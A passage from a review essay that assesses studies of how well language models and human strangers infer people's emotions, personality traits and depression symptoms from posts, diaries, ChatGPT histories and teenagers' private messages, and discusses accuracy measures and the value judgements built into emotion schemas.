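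Human annotators did only slightly better when they shared the author's background. Individually, similar strangers averaged an F1 of .30 and dissimilar ones .28. Combining each group's labels by majority vote makes the gap look much larger, with a median F1 per post of .29 for similar strangers and zero for dissimilar ones. But three people choosing among 28 options can easily pick three different emotions, which leaves no majority and a score of zero. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race barely changed their results.

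Models and strangers both did well when authors used words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which the author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Reddit replies were difficult to judge without the rest of the conversation. Some authors also ticked "neutral" for posts full of emotional language.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Sun and colleagues ran a newer test with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events, labelled by the people who had lived through them, and had five strangers label each of 500 accounts. The stronger models matched or beat the strangers on some tasks. They were weaker at recognising positive emotions and at reconstructing how a person had appraised the event, such as how much control the person felt they had.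 The accounts were easier to interpret than ordinary messages, because a chatbot had interviewed each participant about the event and turned the answers into a narrative.

So a model can infer an author's emotions better than human strangers do and still miss much of what the author reports. Strangers are a weak comparison because they have only the text. Neither study compared the models with a friend or partner, who might know that the author has wanted a dove for years.

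### What people felt and what they chose to show

In Li's study, people labelled what their own posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt. Someone can write a cheerful post about a miserable holiday. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected separate labels for the two in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*. Their 1,101 participants in the UK and Ireland supplied 7,200 posts containing text and an image. For each post, participants labelled the emotion they had felt during the event behind it and the emotion they had expressed in the post. Three strangers then labelled each post in a subset of 1,440.

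The main emotion people felt differed from the main emotion they expressed in about 10% of posts, ranging from 2% of those expressing joy to 15% of those expressing disgust. On these posts, the strangers' F1 was .25 lower than on the full set, and the F1 of a model trained on the other posts was .21 lower. The score measures agreement with the expressed emotion, so a reader who correctly identified the felt emotion instead would also be marked wrong. People often left out negative feelings but rarely expressed feelings they had not had. The 10% probably underestimates how often people hide their feelings, because the sample excluded anyone who hid a feeling by not posting.

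Much of the remaining difficulty came from not knowing what had happened. Bagdon and colleagues asked the strangers to describe the event behind each post and compared their descriptions with the writer's. The strangers' F1 was .34 on the quarter of posts where the descriptions differed most and .61 on the quarter where they were most alike. A text model's F1 rose from .50 to .60 when the researchers trained and tested it on the writers' descriptions of events instead of their posts. A system with access to someone's calendar and messages may find the event there, which would give it an advantage over a reader of one post. But even with a direct description of the event, the model failed to identify many emotions.

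The strangers also agreed with one another (.57) more than with the author (.47). Their agreement came partly from shared mistakes, although dataset builders often treat agreement among annotators as a sign of good labels.

### Measuring agreement on a scale

Ticking "anger" doesn't distinguish irritation from rage. Ratings of valence and activation record such differences, but they need another measure of accuracy. The concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC, is a common choice:

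CCC = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of A + variance of B + (mean of A − mean of B)²)

The covariance measures how far two sets of ratings, A and B, rise and fall together. Suppose a woman rates the valence of three evenings as 1, 2 and 3 on a five-point scale, and a model rates them as 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1 because the model's ratings have the same order and spacing as hers, but each is two points too high. Both variances and the covariance are 2/3, and the means differ by 2, so the CCC is 1.33 ÷ 5.33, or .25. The CCC is 1 only when the ratings are identical, and it would be 0 if the model rated every evening as 2. A constant shift, such as the one Peters and Matz found in personality ratings, therefore lowers the CCC but doesn't affect an ordinary correlation.

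In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) used this measure to test whether models trained on observers' labels can predict speakers' own ratings. They trained one audio model and two text models on podcast clips labelled by observers, and also tested two language models without training them for the task. One test set, MuSE, contains 273 natural monologues of about two minutes each, and the speakers rated themselves straight after each one. The other, IEMOCAP, contains acted conversations, and the speakers later watched the recordings and rated short segments of their own speech.

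| Agreement with the speaker's own rating (CCC) | MuSE, rated at the time | IEMOCAP, rated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Observers, activation | −.18 | .56 |
| Best model, activation | .13 | .53 |
| Observers, valence | .35 | .78 |
| Best model, valence | .34 | .42 |

On the natural monologues, the best model did about as well as human observers for valence, but neither could reliably tell how calm or excited the speakers felt (activation). The audio model had learned how excited a person sounds to other people. It predicted observers' activation ratings of the same monologues with a CCC of .48, but its CCC with the speakers' own ratings was only .03.

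### When the subject matters to the speaker

Models predicted valence much better when speakers were talking about something personally significant. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate the significance of each passage from 1 to 5, based partly on whether the speaker was describing a real or hypothetical event. On MuSE, the same model's valence estimates had a CCC with speakers' ratings of .80 for level 5 passages and .49 for level 4. The models' scores were close to zero at levels 1 and 2. On IEMOCAP, gpt-oss-20B scored .70 at level 5, and the models scored about .25 at the lowest levels.

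No speaker said which passages mattered to them. The researchers checked a random 10% of the significance ratings for obvious errors. But a language model may rate a passage as significant partly because its emotion is explicit, which would also make its valence easy to estimate.

The measure may account for some of the improvement. For errors of a given size, the CCC rises as the ratings become more spread out. If the level 5 passages included both weddings and funerals, their valence would vary widely, and a model could score well by telling very good events from very bad ones. El-Tawil and colleagues report that significance had almost no correlation with valence (.01 on MuSE and −.14 on IEMOCAP). This makes it unlikely that significant passages were mostly pleasant or mostly unpleasant, but a mixture of both extremes would also produce a correlation near zero. Comparing the average size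 of the errors at each level would help settle the question.

If the pattern holds, emotions would be hard to infer from a chat history, because much of it is likely to be requests about code or spreadsheets. A system would do best on the few conversations where someone describes something important to them.

### Following one person's mood

Other researchers have tested models on people's everyday reports, collected over days or months. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people a companion chatbot for two weeks in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*. In 1,093 sessions, participants described an event and rated their feelings, while Claude Opus 4.8 estimated those feelings from the description. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 on short essays or lists of feeling words written by American service workers in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026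 Task 2*. Their system came first among 25 teams in a competition.

In *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees*, Hayashi, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested a small Llama model on 652 daily reports by 11 employees of a Japanese electronics company. Džubur and Pejović studied the text on people's phone screens, rather than what people wrote, in *Inferring a Mobile User's Valence and Arousal through On-Screen Text Analysis*. After five minutes of continuous phone use, their app asked participants how they felt and saved the text displayed during that time. It collected 787 ratings from 12 people, mostly students, in two weeks.

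| Study | Text | Correlation with own valence or happiness | Correlation with own activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | Accounts of events | .67 | .24 |
| Hryhoryeva and colleagues | Answers to "How are you feeling?" | .67 | .55 |
| Hayashi and colleagues | End-of-day reports | −.05 to .81, by person | Not measured |
| Džubur and Pejović | Text on the phone screen | .14 | .00 |

The writers in the competition were asked directly about their feelings, so many of them named those feelings. Turning "exhausted" in a list of feeling words into a number requires much less inference than working out from a sick-leave note that someone is under pressure. The high activation score also came largely from people whose earlier entries and ratings GPT-5 had as examples, and those examples may have shown it how each person used the scale.

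Text did little to help predict how a person's mood would change next. In the competition's baselines, predictions from a simple formula using only the last rating correlated at .62 with the next change in valence, and adding the text lowered the correlation to .43. The formula works because a more ordinary mood tends to follow an unusually good one.

The screen text contained very little information about mood. The figures in the table compare people's ratings with how positive and how intense the text was. Džubur and Pejović also asked GPT-5-nano, a small model, to predict the ratings directly, giving it either written instructions or a few of the person's earlier examples. For seven of the ten people with enough data, neither method beat always guessing that person's average valence, and for eight of the ten, neither beat always guessing their average activation. Much of the text came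 from Instagram, YouTube and Reddit, so other people probably wrote it, and someone can read bad news while feeling content.

An earlier test seemed more promising, but it analysed only two students and compared the model with a very weak baseline. In *Predicting Affective States from Screen Text Sentiment*, Teng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted weekly feelings far better than linear regression did. But the regression's average error for one student's rating of "inspired" was 4.78 on a scale from 1 to 5, where a prediction within the scale can be off by at most 4.

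### Differences between people and between days

When a correlation is calculated over everyone's reports, a model can score well by recognising that some people are generally happier than others, even if it cannot tell one person's good days from their bad ones. A system that adapts to its user's current mood needs to tell those days apart.

Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, tested separately how well language models could tell people apart and how well they could track one person's changes from day to day. For about two weeks, 108 people recorded a one-minute diary each day about the day's most significant event and filled in a mental-health questionnaire each evening. Six language models, including GPT-5, rated the diaries, and the researchers averaged their ratings. For negative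 feelings, the averaged ratings correlated with people's own answers at .61 when comparing different people's usual levels, and at .43 when comparing each person's days. The questionnaire covered the whole day and the diary only one event, so even a perfect reading of the diary would not have fully matched the answers.

A feature of writing that tracks one person's stress over time may not help compare stress between people. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, people reported more stress on days when their text contained more physical complaints than usual for them. But people who wrote more about physical complaints overall did not report significantly more stress than others.

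Accuracy varied widely between users in Hayashi and colleagues' study. For nine of the 11 employees, the model's estimates correlated with their daily happiness ratings at between .39 and .81. For another, the correlation was −.05. That employee often used the phrase "A nice day that...", so the model's estimates may have reflected a writing habit rather than mood. The remaining employee rated every day as 8 out of 10, so no correlation could be calculated. A company that bought such a system because of its average accuracy would not know which employees' moods it estimated poorly.

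Users may not notice the errors either. In Quan's study, participants' ratings of how well the chatbot understood them had almost no relation to the size of its errors. They never saw its numerical estimates, and judged it by its questions and sympathetic replies. Still, eight of the 19 participants said that the chatbot had recognised the general direction of a feeling but misjudged its strength. "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad", one explained. Another began to soften her wording to keep the chatbot from exaggerating her distress, so its mistakes had started to change the text it was reading.

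### Whether people's own reports are a fair standard

Some of these errors may be in the self-reports rather than the models' readings, since people can answer carelessly and their memories change. One of Džubur and Pejović's participants put almost every answer at the exact centre of the grid over two weeks, which could reflect neutral moods or hasty answers. Li and colleagues kept author labels that looked doubtful because no one else could check what the author had felt.

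Random carelessness in self-reports limits how well any model can score. If a self-report has a reliability of .5, meaning that half of its variation is noise, even a perfect measure of the underlying feeling would correlate with it at only about .71. But carelessness alone is a poor explanation for the weak results on activation, because in Quan's study the same people rated their valence and activation in the same sessions, and Claude did far better on valence. Either people are much less certain how activated they feel, or their words contain little evidence of it. The chatbot also worked from transcripts, which left out tone of voice even when participants spoke to it.

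The timing of a self-report may also matter. El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that observers agreed more closely with speakers in IEMOCAP than in MuSE because the IEMOCAP speakers rated themselves afterwards. This is plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways. IEMOCAP contains acting, and actors try to make emotions visible. Its speakers also rated segments of about four seconds, while MuSE speakers gave one rating for a two-minute monologue in which their feelings could have changed. To separate these explanations, the same people would need to rate the same recordings both at the time and later.

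Even if later ratings agree better with observers' ratings, they are not necessarily more accurate. Someone watching a recording of themselves sees and hears what an observer does, and may partly judge how they looked instead of remembering how they felt. The right standard also depends on the use. An assistant deciding whether to interrupt someone needs to know how they feel now, but a diary app for looking back on a difficult month could reasonably rely on how people remember feeling.

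## Personality and mental health inferred from chat histories and private messages

A lasting trait should be easier to infer than a passing mood because a system can draw on months of messages, so one joke or bad evening matters less. Researchers have recently tested this on diaries, chatbot histories and private messages. Some models' inferences matched people's own answers about as well as a friend's would, while others were no better than guesses.

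### People talking about themselves

Models have done best with recordings of people talking freely about their own lives. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used spontaneous streams of thought from one sample and daily video diaries from another, with a little over 160 people in all. Seven commercial language models scored each speaker on the Big Five without training for the task. The average of the seven models' scores agreed with people's own questionnaires better than any single model's scores did. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) gives the correlation for the streams of thought as .415. Peters and Matz had reached .29 with Facebook updates.

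A correlation of .415 accounts for about 17% of the variation between people. Wigler and colleagues cite much higher correlations, from .86 to .92, between the answers people gave when they took the same personality questionnaire twice, 13 days apart.

Friends and family are a fairer comparison. Wright and colleagues report that their models' ratings matched people's self-ratings at least as closely as other people's ratings usually do, a benchmark taken from other studies with other participants. According to *Say what’s on your mind*, the University of Michigan's press release about the study, the models were not tested against the judgements of friends or family, though the release also suggests that AI may understand someone better than close family and friends do.

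The models also had an advantage on this measure because the researchers asked them to answer the personality questions as the speaker would. If a sister knows that her brother is less patient than he believes, her disagreement with his questionnaire would count as an error even though she is right.

Strangers' ratings can reach similar correlations for some traits. In *AVI-Personality* (2026), observers watched recorded job interviews with questions designed to bring out particular traits. Their ratings correlated with the interviewees' self-ratings at .42 for extraversion and .41 for conscientiousness, but only .25 for agreeableness.

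Ringwald and colleagues used the diary sample again to score five kinds of psychological problem. The models did best on negative feelings. Their scores for people's usual levels of the five problems had an average correlation of .42 with the daily questionnaires, close to the .43 to .45 that earlier research had found between people's own reports of such problems and reports by others who knew them. The average correlation with a questionnaire from the start of the study was lower, at .28. Part of the agreement with the daily questionnaires may therefore come from their covering the same two weeks as the diaries.

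The models' scores for antagonism, which covers hostile and callous behaviour, were almost unrelated to trained interviewers' assessments of the same people. People's own daily reports of antagonism matched those assessments no better. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't mention such behaviour when they describe their day, but admit to it when asked directly. A system that reads only what people volunteer would tend to miss it.

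### Asking a chatbot for help

Most people ask chatbots for help with tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet or rewriting an email. These conversations contain much less information about personality than a written stream of thought does.

*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, 2024) compared three sets of instructions for a GPT-4 chatbot. When the instructions told the chatbot to draw out information about personality, its estimates had an average correlation of .443 with users' questionnaire scores. The average fell to .218 when the instructions put more emphasis on natural conversation. When the chatbot behaved as an ordinary helpful assistant, the average was .117, and the correlation for one trait was zero. The model was the same in all three conditions, so the kind of conversation probably caused the difference.

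Users found the probing conversations as natural and pleasant as the ones that emphasised natural talk. A company could therefore learn much more about its users by changing what its chatbot asks, and users might not mind or notice.

For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT chats from 668 people, about 93 per person. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to choose one of three classes for each trait, such as low, medium or high. The model beat random guessing in several cases. For extraversion, its accuracy was 44% better than the baseline when it used chats about relationships and personal reflection.

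This 44% is a relative gain, not a gain in percentage points, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. If the baseline was random guessing among three equally common classes, its accuracy was 33%, and a 44% improvement gives 48%. If the baseline was always choosing the most common class, and 40% of people belonged to that class, the same improvement gives 58%.

An accuracy of 48% would be respectable for three equal classes, because predictions that correlate at .4 with a questionnaire place only about 45% of people in the correct third if scores follow a bell curve. However, Cögendez and colleagues give extraversion as an example of what the model could do with one kind of chat, and with five traits and several kinds of chat, some combinations will do better than others partly by luck.

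Desmarais (2026) reports in the Euronews article *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that accuracy reached 61%, which is hard to interpret without a baseline. Accuracy was highest for agreeableness and emotional stability and lowest for conscientiousness. It improved with longer histories, as we would expect if each chat adds a little evidence.

### Looking for depression in ChatGPT histories

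*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) used more text per person, with 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the US, UK and Canada, an average of about 244 each. The participants also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Of these, 195 scored 10 or higher, the threshold for moderate symptoms, though such a score isn't a diagnosis.

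On average, these 195 people had 5.7% of their ChatGPT conversations about mental health, compared with 3.1% for the others. They held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 pm and 5 am, compared with 9.7% for the others. They also used "I" and similar words more often, about 31 times per thousand words rather than 25, which agrees with the earlier studies of Twitter and Facebook.

The groups differed clearly, but the differences were not much use for identifying individuals. The largest was in how often people sought support, which those with more symptoms did in 11.3% of the conversations analysed for this purpose, compared with 5.3% for those with fewer. The two averages were .46 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed bell curves and one person were drawn from each, choosing the one who sought more support would identify the person with more symptoms about 63% of the time.

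Sehgal and colleagues then tried to predict from language alone who had reached the threshold. Their best classifier counted categories of words in users' messages, such as pronouns and words about anxiety. Its AUC was .591, meaning that it scored a random user who had reached the threshold above a random user who hadn't about 59% of the time. At the default cut-off, it flagged 49% of the users who had reached the threshold (recall .487), and 34% of the users it flagged had reached it (precision .341).

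The classifier found about 95 of the 195 people with at least moderate symptoms and wrongly flagged about 184 of the other 571. Overall, it was right about 63% of the time, whereas classifying all 766 people as below the threshold for moderate symptoms would have been right 75% of the time.

The sample included an unusually large share of people with symptoms, about one in four. If a company ran the classifier on a population in which 5% were affected, far more of its flags would be wrong. Precision depends on this share, called the base rate:

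precision = recall × base rate ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The false alarm rate is the share of unaffected people the classifier flags, here 184 ÷ 571, or 32%. The table is based on the assumption that this rate and the recall stay the same in the new population.

| | Sehgal and colleagues' sample | 10,000 people, 5% affected |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | 195 | 500 |
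| Correctly flagged | 95 | 244 |
| Missed | 100 | 256 |
| Unaffected | 571 | 9,500 |
| Wrongly flagged | 184 | 3,061 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 34% | 7% |

In the second population, about 13 of every 14 flagged people would be below the threshold. Being flagged would raise someone's estimated risk from 5% to 7%, and not being flagged would lower it to about 4%. A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false alarms but miss more affected people.

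Better classifiers also produce many false positives when a condition is uncommon. In this population of 10,000 people, 500 of whom are affected, a classifier that found 85% of affected people and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest would correctly flag 425 people and wrongly flag 1,425, so only 23% of its flags would be correct.

Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the prediction is too weak for screening, and their results support this. The results don't establish that chat histories contain so little information, because word counts ignore most of what a sentence means. The classifier also did not use the time of day or the topics of conversation, on which the groups differed. The questionnaire covered only two weeks, while many histories covered months. Eichstaedt and colleagues' Facebook model did slightly better when it used only the most recent six months of posts.

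### Ten models and eighty teenagers' messages

In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) tested language models that could read whole conversations. Eighty participants recruited from an American study of depression and suicide risk among 12- to 18-year-olds donated their Instagram direct messages and answered questionnaires about eight aspects of their lives over the previous month.

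The archives held 2.4 million messages, about two thirds of them written by people who had not joined the study. To protect privacy, the researchers used software to remove names and other identifying details, never read the donated messages, and ran the models on the project's own secure computers. Because the strongest commercial systems could not run there, the team used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including versions of gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen.

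The models received only messages from the 30 days that the questionnaires covered. A month of a teenager's messages is mostly small talk, so the team compared several ways of finding the relevant parts. Searching with a questionnaire's wording works badly because people don't text that way. The most successful method had a model write templates of how an experience might appear in a conversation, such as "{someone} can't sleep because they keep {doing something}", and then search for similar messages. For questions about negative experiences with peers, this method raised the share of exactly correct answers from 62% to 75%.

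The table shows this method's results for the eight questionnaires. Closeness is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale. Relative spread compares the variation in the predictions to the variation in the teenagers' own scores.

| What the questionnaire measured | Closeness | Correlation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking about mental health online | 82% | .38 | .92 |
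| Discrimination on social media | 87% | .31 | .95 |
| Negative experiences with peers | 92% | .27 | 1.10 |
| Social media disturbing sleep | 74% | .05 | .74 |
| Belonging | 76% | .05 | .50 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83% | −.14 | .45 |
| Support from friends and followers | 69% | −.22 | .58 |
| Problematic internet use | 74% | −.23 | .55 |

The first three questionnaires mainly cover events that can happen in a message, such as an insult or a conversation about self-harm. The other five depend more on how the teenagers saw their own lives, and on those the models could not distinguish higher scorers from lower ones. The two largest negative correlations are borderline, since a sample of about 80 people would produce a value at least that far from zero about one time in 20 if the true correlation were zero. The correlation of .27 for negative experiences is only slightly stronger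 evidence that the models could distinguish people on that questionnaire.

### How a close prediction can miss the differences between people

Social comparison and talking about mental health have almost the same closeness in the table, 83% and 82%, but their correlations are −.14 and .38. To see how this can happen, suppose five teenagers rate their sense of belonging as 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model predicts 4.2, 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8. The average error is 1.32 points on a scale six points wide, so the closeness is 78%. But the correlation is −1, because the model ranks the teenagers in reverse order, with the highest prediction for the one who reported the weakest sense of belonging.

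The model does well on closeness because its predictions stay near the middle, where none can be very wrong. Ding and colleagues found the same kind of compression for belonging, where the models' predictions varied only half as much as the teenagers' own scores. A school counsellor looking for pupils who felt isolated would learn almost nothing from such predictions, even if the supplier truthfully described them as 76% accurate.

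Exact-match rates can also mislead. The models gave exactly the right answer to 85% of the questions about discrimination, but if most of the teenagers had experienced none, a model could score high by always answering "no". The correlation of .31 is better evidence that the models detected differences between the teenagers.

### Support offered and support felt

Ding and colleagues also examined how the models explained their predictions. They took 204 reasoning traces, the text that these models write before answering. Half came from predictions with small errors and half from predictions with large ones. The researchers sorted the evidence in the traces into 33 types and coded the function of each sentence, such as quoting a message or inferring a feeling.

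In one reasoning trace, a DeepSeek model found that a participant's friends had replied supportively, listened to their concerns and offered practical help. It treated these messages as direct evidence of support, which it reasoned called for a higher score. It predicted a support score of 3.8, but the participant's own score was 0.

Ding and colleagues interpret the questionnaire as measuring whether participants felt supported, but the messages showed only that friends had offered support. People whose friends often send comforting messages may often be in distress, so more visible support could go with feeling less supported. The search templates lowered the closeness of the support predictions from 73% to 69%, perhaps because the templates found more of these comforting messages.

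The participant's answer may also be wrong. In their summary, Ding and colleagues describe the questionnaire as a measure of supportive interactions that people received, not only of how supported they felt. If so, a participant whose friends had listened and offered help could have scored 0 because they forgot or answered carelessly. A follow-up question to the participant would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study used only donated messages and completed questionnaires.

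Other errors were similar. One model predicted the maximum score of 7 for belonging, based on affectionate emojis and plenty of friendly conversation, for a participant who had scored 2. Another predicted 0 for problematic internet use because no message linked social media to anxiety or withdrawal, but the participant had scored 3.33. Few teenagers would tell their friends about such a problem, so its absence from the messages was weak evidence that the participant did not have it. A third model inferred that a participant probably stayed off social media before bed because their last message of the day usually came at about 5 pm, although people can scroll for hours without messaging anyone.

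Even when the relevant events were visible, the models sometimes attributed them to the wrong person. One model found several mentions of suicidal thoughts, combined the participant's messages with friends' disclosures, and predicted a score of 3.5 for how often the participant talked about mental health online. The participant's score was 0. In more accurate reasoning traces, the models checked who had said what and to whom. One model excluded an insult about someone's identity because it concerned someone other than the participant.

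These traces illustrate possible mistakes but can't show how common each one is, because the researchers chose predictions with especially small or large errors. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Ringwald and colleagues give the same warning about the explanations they obtained from GPT-5.

Ding and colleagues call this issue "evidence–construct alignment", meaning how well a person's traces supply the evidence that a claim about them requires. A claim that someone received an insult requires a message, its sender and its target. A claim that social media disturbs someone's sleep requires evidence of causation, and a claim that someone feels supported requires their own view of what their friends did. In the sick-leave example, the woman's messages show that she offered to work while ill. The claim "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick" requires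 further evidence, such as a remark that she felt unable to refuse.

A stronger model might find that remark more reliably, but if she had never written it, the model could only guess her feelings from what people in her position usually feel. Ding and colleagues suggest that systems should report what they observed and, when there is little evidence of how someone feels, either leave the feeling unspecified or ask about it.

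### Why the results differ

The diaries worked so well partly because they often contained evidence of the feelings being estimated. Their instructions asked people to describe how they had felt during the day's most important event. Negative feelings are as subjective as a sense of belonging, yet Ringwald and colleagues' models estimated them much better than Ding and colleagues' models estimated belonging. Peters's comparison of three chatbots is firmer evidence that relevant content improves the estimates, because little changed between the chatbots except the conversation.

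A long conversation with another person doesn't guarantee an accurate inference, though. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) found that most of the methods it tested on real interviews had limited agreement with people's own ratings. Extraversion was one of the hardest traits to infer, although it was one of the easiest for the human observers in *AVI-Personality*, who watched videos. Extraversion may be easier to see and hear than to read in a transcript.

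The studies differed in their methods as well as their texts. Wright and colleagues averaged the scores of seven commercial models, which cancels out some of each model's errors. Cögendez and colleagues trained a small model from 2019, and Sehgal and colleagues used a classifier based on word counts. Neither team tested how much a strong current model could infer from a person's whole chat history, so their weak results don't show that a chatbot company could learn little about its users.

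Training a model for the task can help considerably. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared several methods on written answers to open questions. The more the researchers had adapted a model to the task, the better it agreed with people's own ratings. Among the earlier studies of real text that Wigler and colleagues list, the highest correlation (.53) also came from a model with additional training. Wright and colleagues' models may have done well without task-specific training partly because the researchers averaged the results of several models.

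The studies reported their results in different units, which makes some of them look further apart than they are. If scores follow a bell curve, Sehgal and colleagues' AUC of .591 corresponds to a correlation of about .19 with symptom severity. Wright and colleagues' correlation of .415 would correspond to an AUC of about .70 at the same threshold, almost the same as Eichstaedt and colleagues' result for depression on Facebook. With three equal classes, a system with that correlation would place about 46% of people correctly, a 38% improvement on chance. A company selling such a system could truthfully advertise the 38% improvement or say that it ranks 70% of pairs correctly, without mentioning that its predictions account for only 17% of the variation between people.

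## The value judgements inside a schema of a person's perspective

Every accuracy figure for personality or depression presupposes the categories of a questionnaire. A model could reproduce someone's extraversion score exactly without showing that extraversion was worth recording. Shin and colleagues raise this issue in one sentence near the end of their paper on situation graphs, calling any ontology for human perspective "inherently normative" and asking for scrutiny from several disciplines. A normative statement concerns what is good, appropriate or important, not only what is the case. Shin and colleagues don't identify the value judgements in their own ontology, but several are visible in its design.

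### The choices in one schema

The list of emotions is one of these value judgements, because whoever writes it has to guess which feelings will matter to the people using the graphs. The data contain eight latent values in the paper's first version, six emotions and two valences, and seven in the revised version. The permitted list may be longer, but "Stressed" is the only emotion named in the first version, and it is debatable whether stress is an emotion. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis on emotion recognition technology, criticises computer scientists for sometimes reducing emotion too far and sometimes counting too much as emotion, including stress and even politeness. "Stressed" is a sensible entry for a dataset about a marketing analyst, but it would be much less useful than "longing" in a system for bereaved people.

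The paper's introduction also lists goals, values and interpretations as things to represent, but the latent relations it names lead only to an emotion or a valence. The woman who offered to finish the client handoff while she had a fever may have been hoping for a promotion. A graph of that morning could record that she felt stressed and that stress is unpleasant, but its latent part could not record what she wanted.

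A graph can represent mixed feelings by containing both "woman, feels, relieved" and "woman, feels, stressed", but the published description includes no way to record which feeling was stronger. There are only two valences, presumably positive and negative, so neither fits a neutral feeling.

The absence of a feeling is harder to represent. Shin and colleagues require every graph to meet "minimal completeness conditions" but don't list them, so it is unclear whether a graph must include an emotion. If it must, the system has to attribute a feeling even to someone who spent the morning renewing a parking permit. If an emotion is optional, a graph without one is ambiguous, because the person may have felt nothing in particular or her traces may have given no clue to what she felt.

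The scoring rule also favours naming an emotion. Under F1, adding one more triple raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. At GPT-4o's soft F1 of .424, naming any emotion with more than about a 21% chance of being right would raise the expected score. Using F1 therefore implies a judgement about how bad a false claim is compared with a missing one, and most people would probably want much better odds before a system recorded what they felt.

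Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their schema can't capture culturally specific norms. Their fictional persona, Elise Navarro, is Filipino, and Tagalog has a word, *tampo*, for a hurt withdrawal from someone close, who is supposed to notice and coax the person back. If Elise's short replies to her sister were *tampo*, a model using a schema without this category might label them as anger. An assistant that then advised the sister to give Elise some space would be wrong, because Elise would be waiting for her sister to coax her back.

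The most consequential choice may be what counts as a problem. In the paper's example of a user heading for a crisis, ordinary metrics show only "decreased engagement", which is a problem for the company whose product she has stopped using. Describing her as heading for a crisis identifies a problem for her and gives someone a reason to step in. But the sparse replies and avoidance that are supposed to reveal the crisis also fit a person who has a cold and wants a week to herself, which isn't a problem for her or the company.

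### Where the categories come from

Psychology has no settled view of emotion that a designer could copy to avoid these choices. *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems (Research Summary)* (Royer, 2021) summarises a paper by Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey that sorts theories of emotion into three families. These treat an emotion as a conscious feeling, a judgement about something, or a state that motivates behaviour. Many theorists combine them. The philosopher Jesse Prinz calls the question of which components are essential the "problem of parts", and the question of how they work together the "problem of plenty".

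Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions belongs to the third family. *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion* describes how Ekman took a set of flash cards to the Fore people of Papua New Guinea in 1967 to look for evidence that all humans share a small number of innate emotions. His best-known list has six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. According to Royer, most commercial emotion AI relies on this theory despite its shaky scientific grounding, because it implies that each emotion has bodily signals a machine can detect. A short, closed list is also convenient for a classifier. But Ekman's evidence concerned faces, so it doesn't support sorting text messages into the same six categories.

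James Russell's circumplex model, published in 1980, places feelings on a circle according to their valence and activation. A system using it doesn't need a list of emotions and can register small changes that a list would miss. But the model places some very different feelings close together. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and highly activated, although a frightened person and an angry one usually need different things from a listener.

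The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that emotions are not ready-made kinds but are constructed by people from the context, their personal history and the concepts they have available (Inoshita, 2026, *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*). The same pounding heart could become stage fright in one person and excitement in another. If she is right, no fixed list of emotions will suit everyone, and a system that tells a user "you seem anxious" may supply the concept the user then uses to construct the feeling.

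The situation graph schema combines elements of the first two theories. It has a list of named emotions, as Ekman's theory does, and includes one of Russell's two dimensions but not the other, activation. Prégent suggests treating the rival theories as complementary views of what emotions do. That works well in philosophy, but a database designer still has to choose which columns to include.

### One message under three schemas

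Suppose a woman whose mother died in the spring sends a friend this message: "Finally did Mum's wardrobe. Found a shopping list in her coat, eggs, stamps, NOT the cheap tea, and laughed till I cried. So quiet here now."

| Schema | Plausible description | What it leaves out | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic emotions | Sadness | The laughter, and any difference between grief and disappointment | Try to cheer her up |
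| Valence and activation | Unpleasant, low activation | Her mother, and any difference between grief and boredom | Suggest an activity, and check whether the score improves |
| Free text | "Is grieving her mother and beginning to find comfort in happy memories" | The quiet house she ended on | Encourage her to share more memories |

None of these descriptions is simply false. A basic-emotions classifier could also have chosen happiness because of the laughter. Even her tears are ambiguous. IFOW, a British research institute on the future of work, points out that a tear can mean grief, joy or boredom. A classifier that must pick one label cannot record that she was laughing and crying at the same time.

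Averaging creates a different problem, because opposite feelings can cancel out. If the laughter has a valence of +0.6 and the quiet house −0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1, the mean is 0. Her message would then have the same valence as a neutral one about which day the bins go out. A system could avoid this by scoring each sentence separately, but somebody would still have to decide how long a period counts as one moment.

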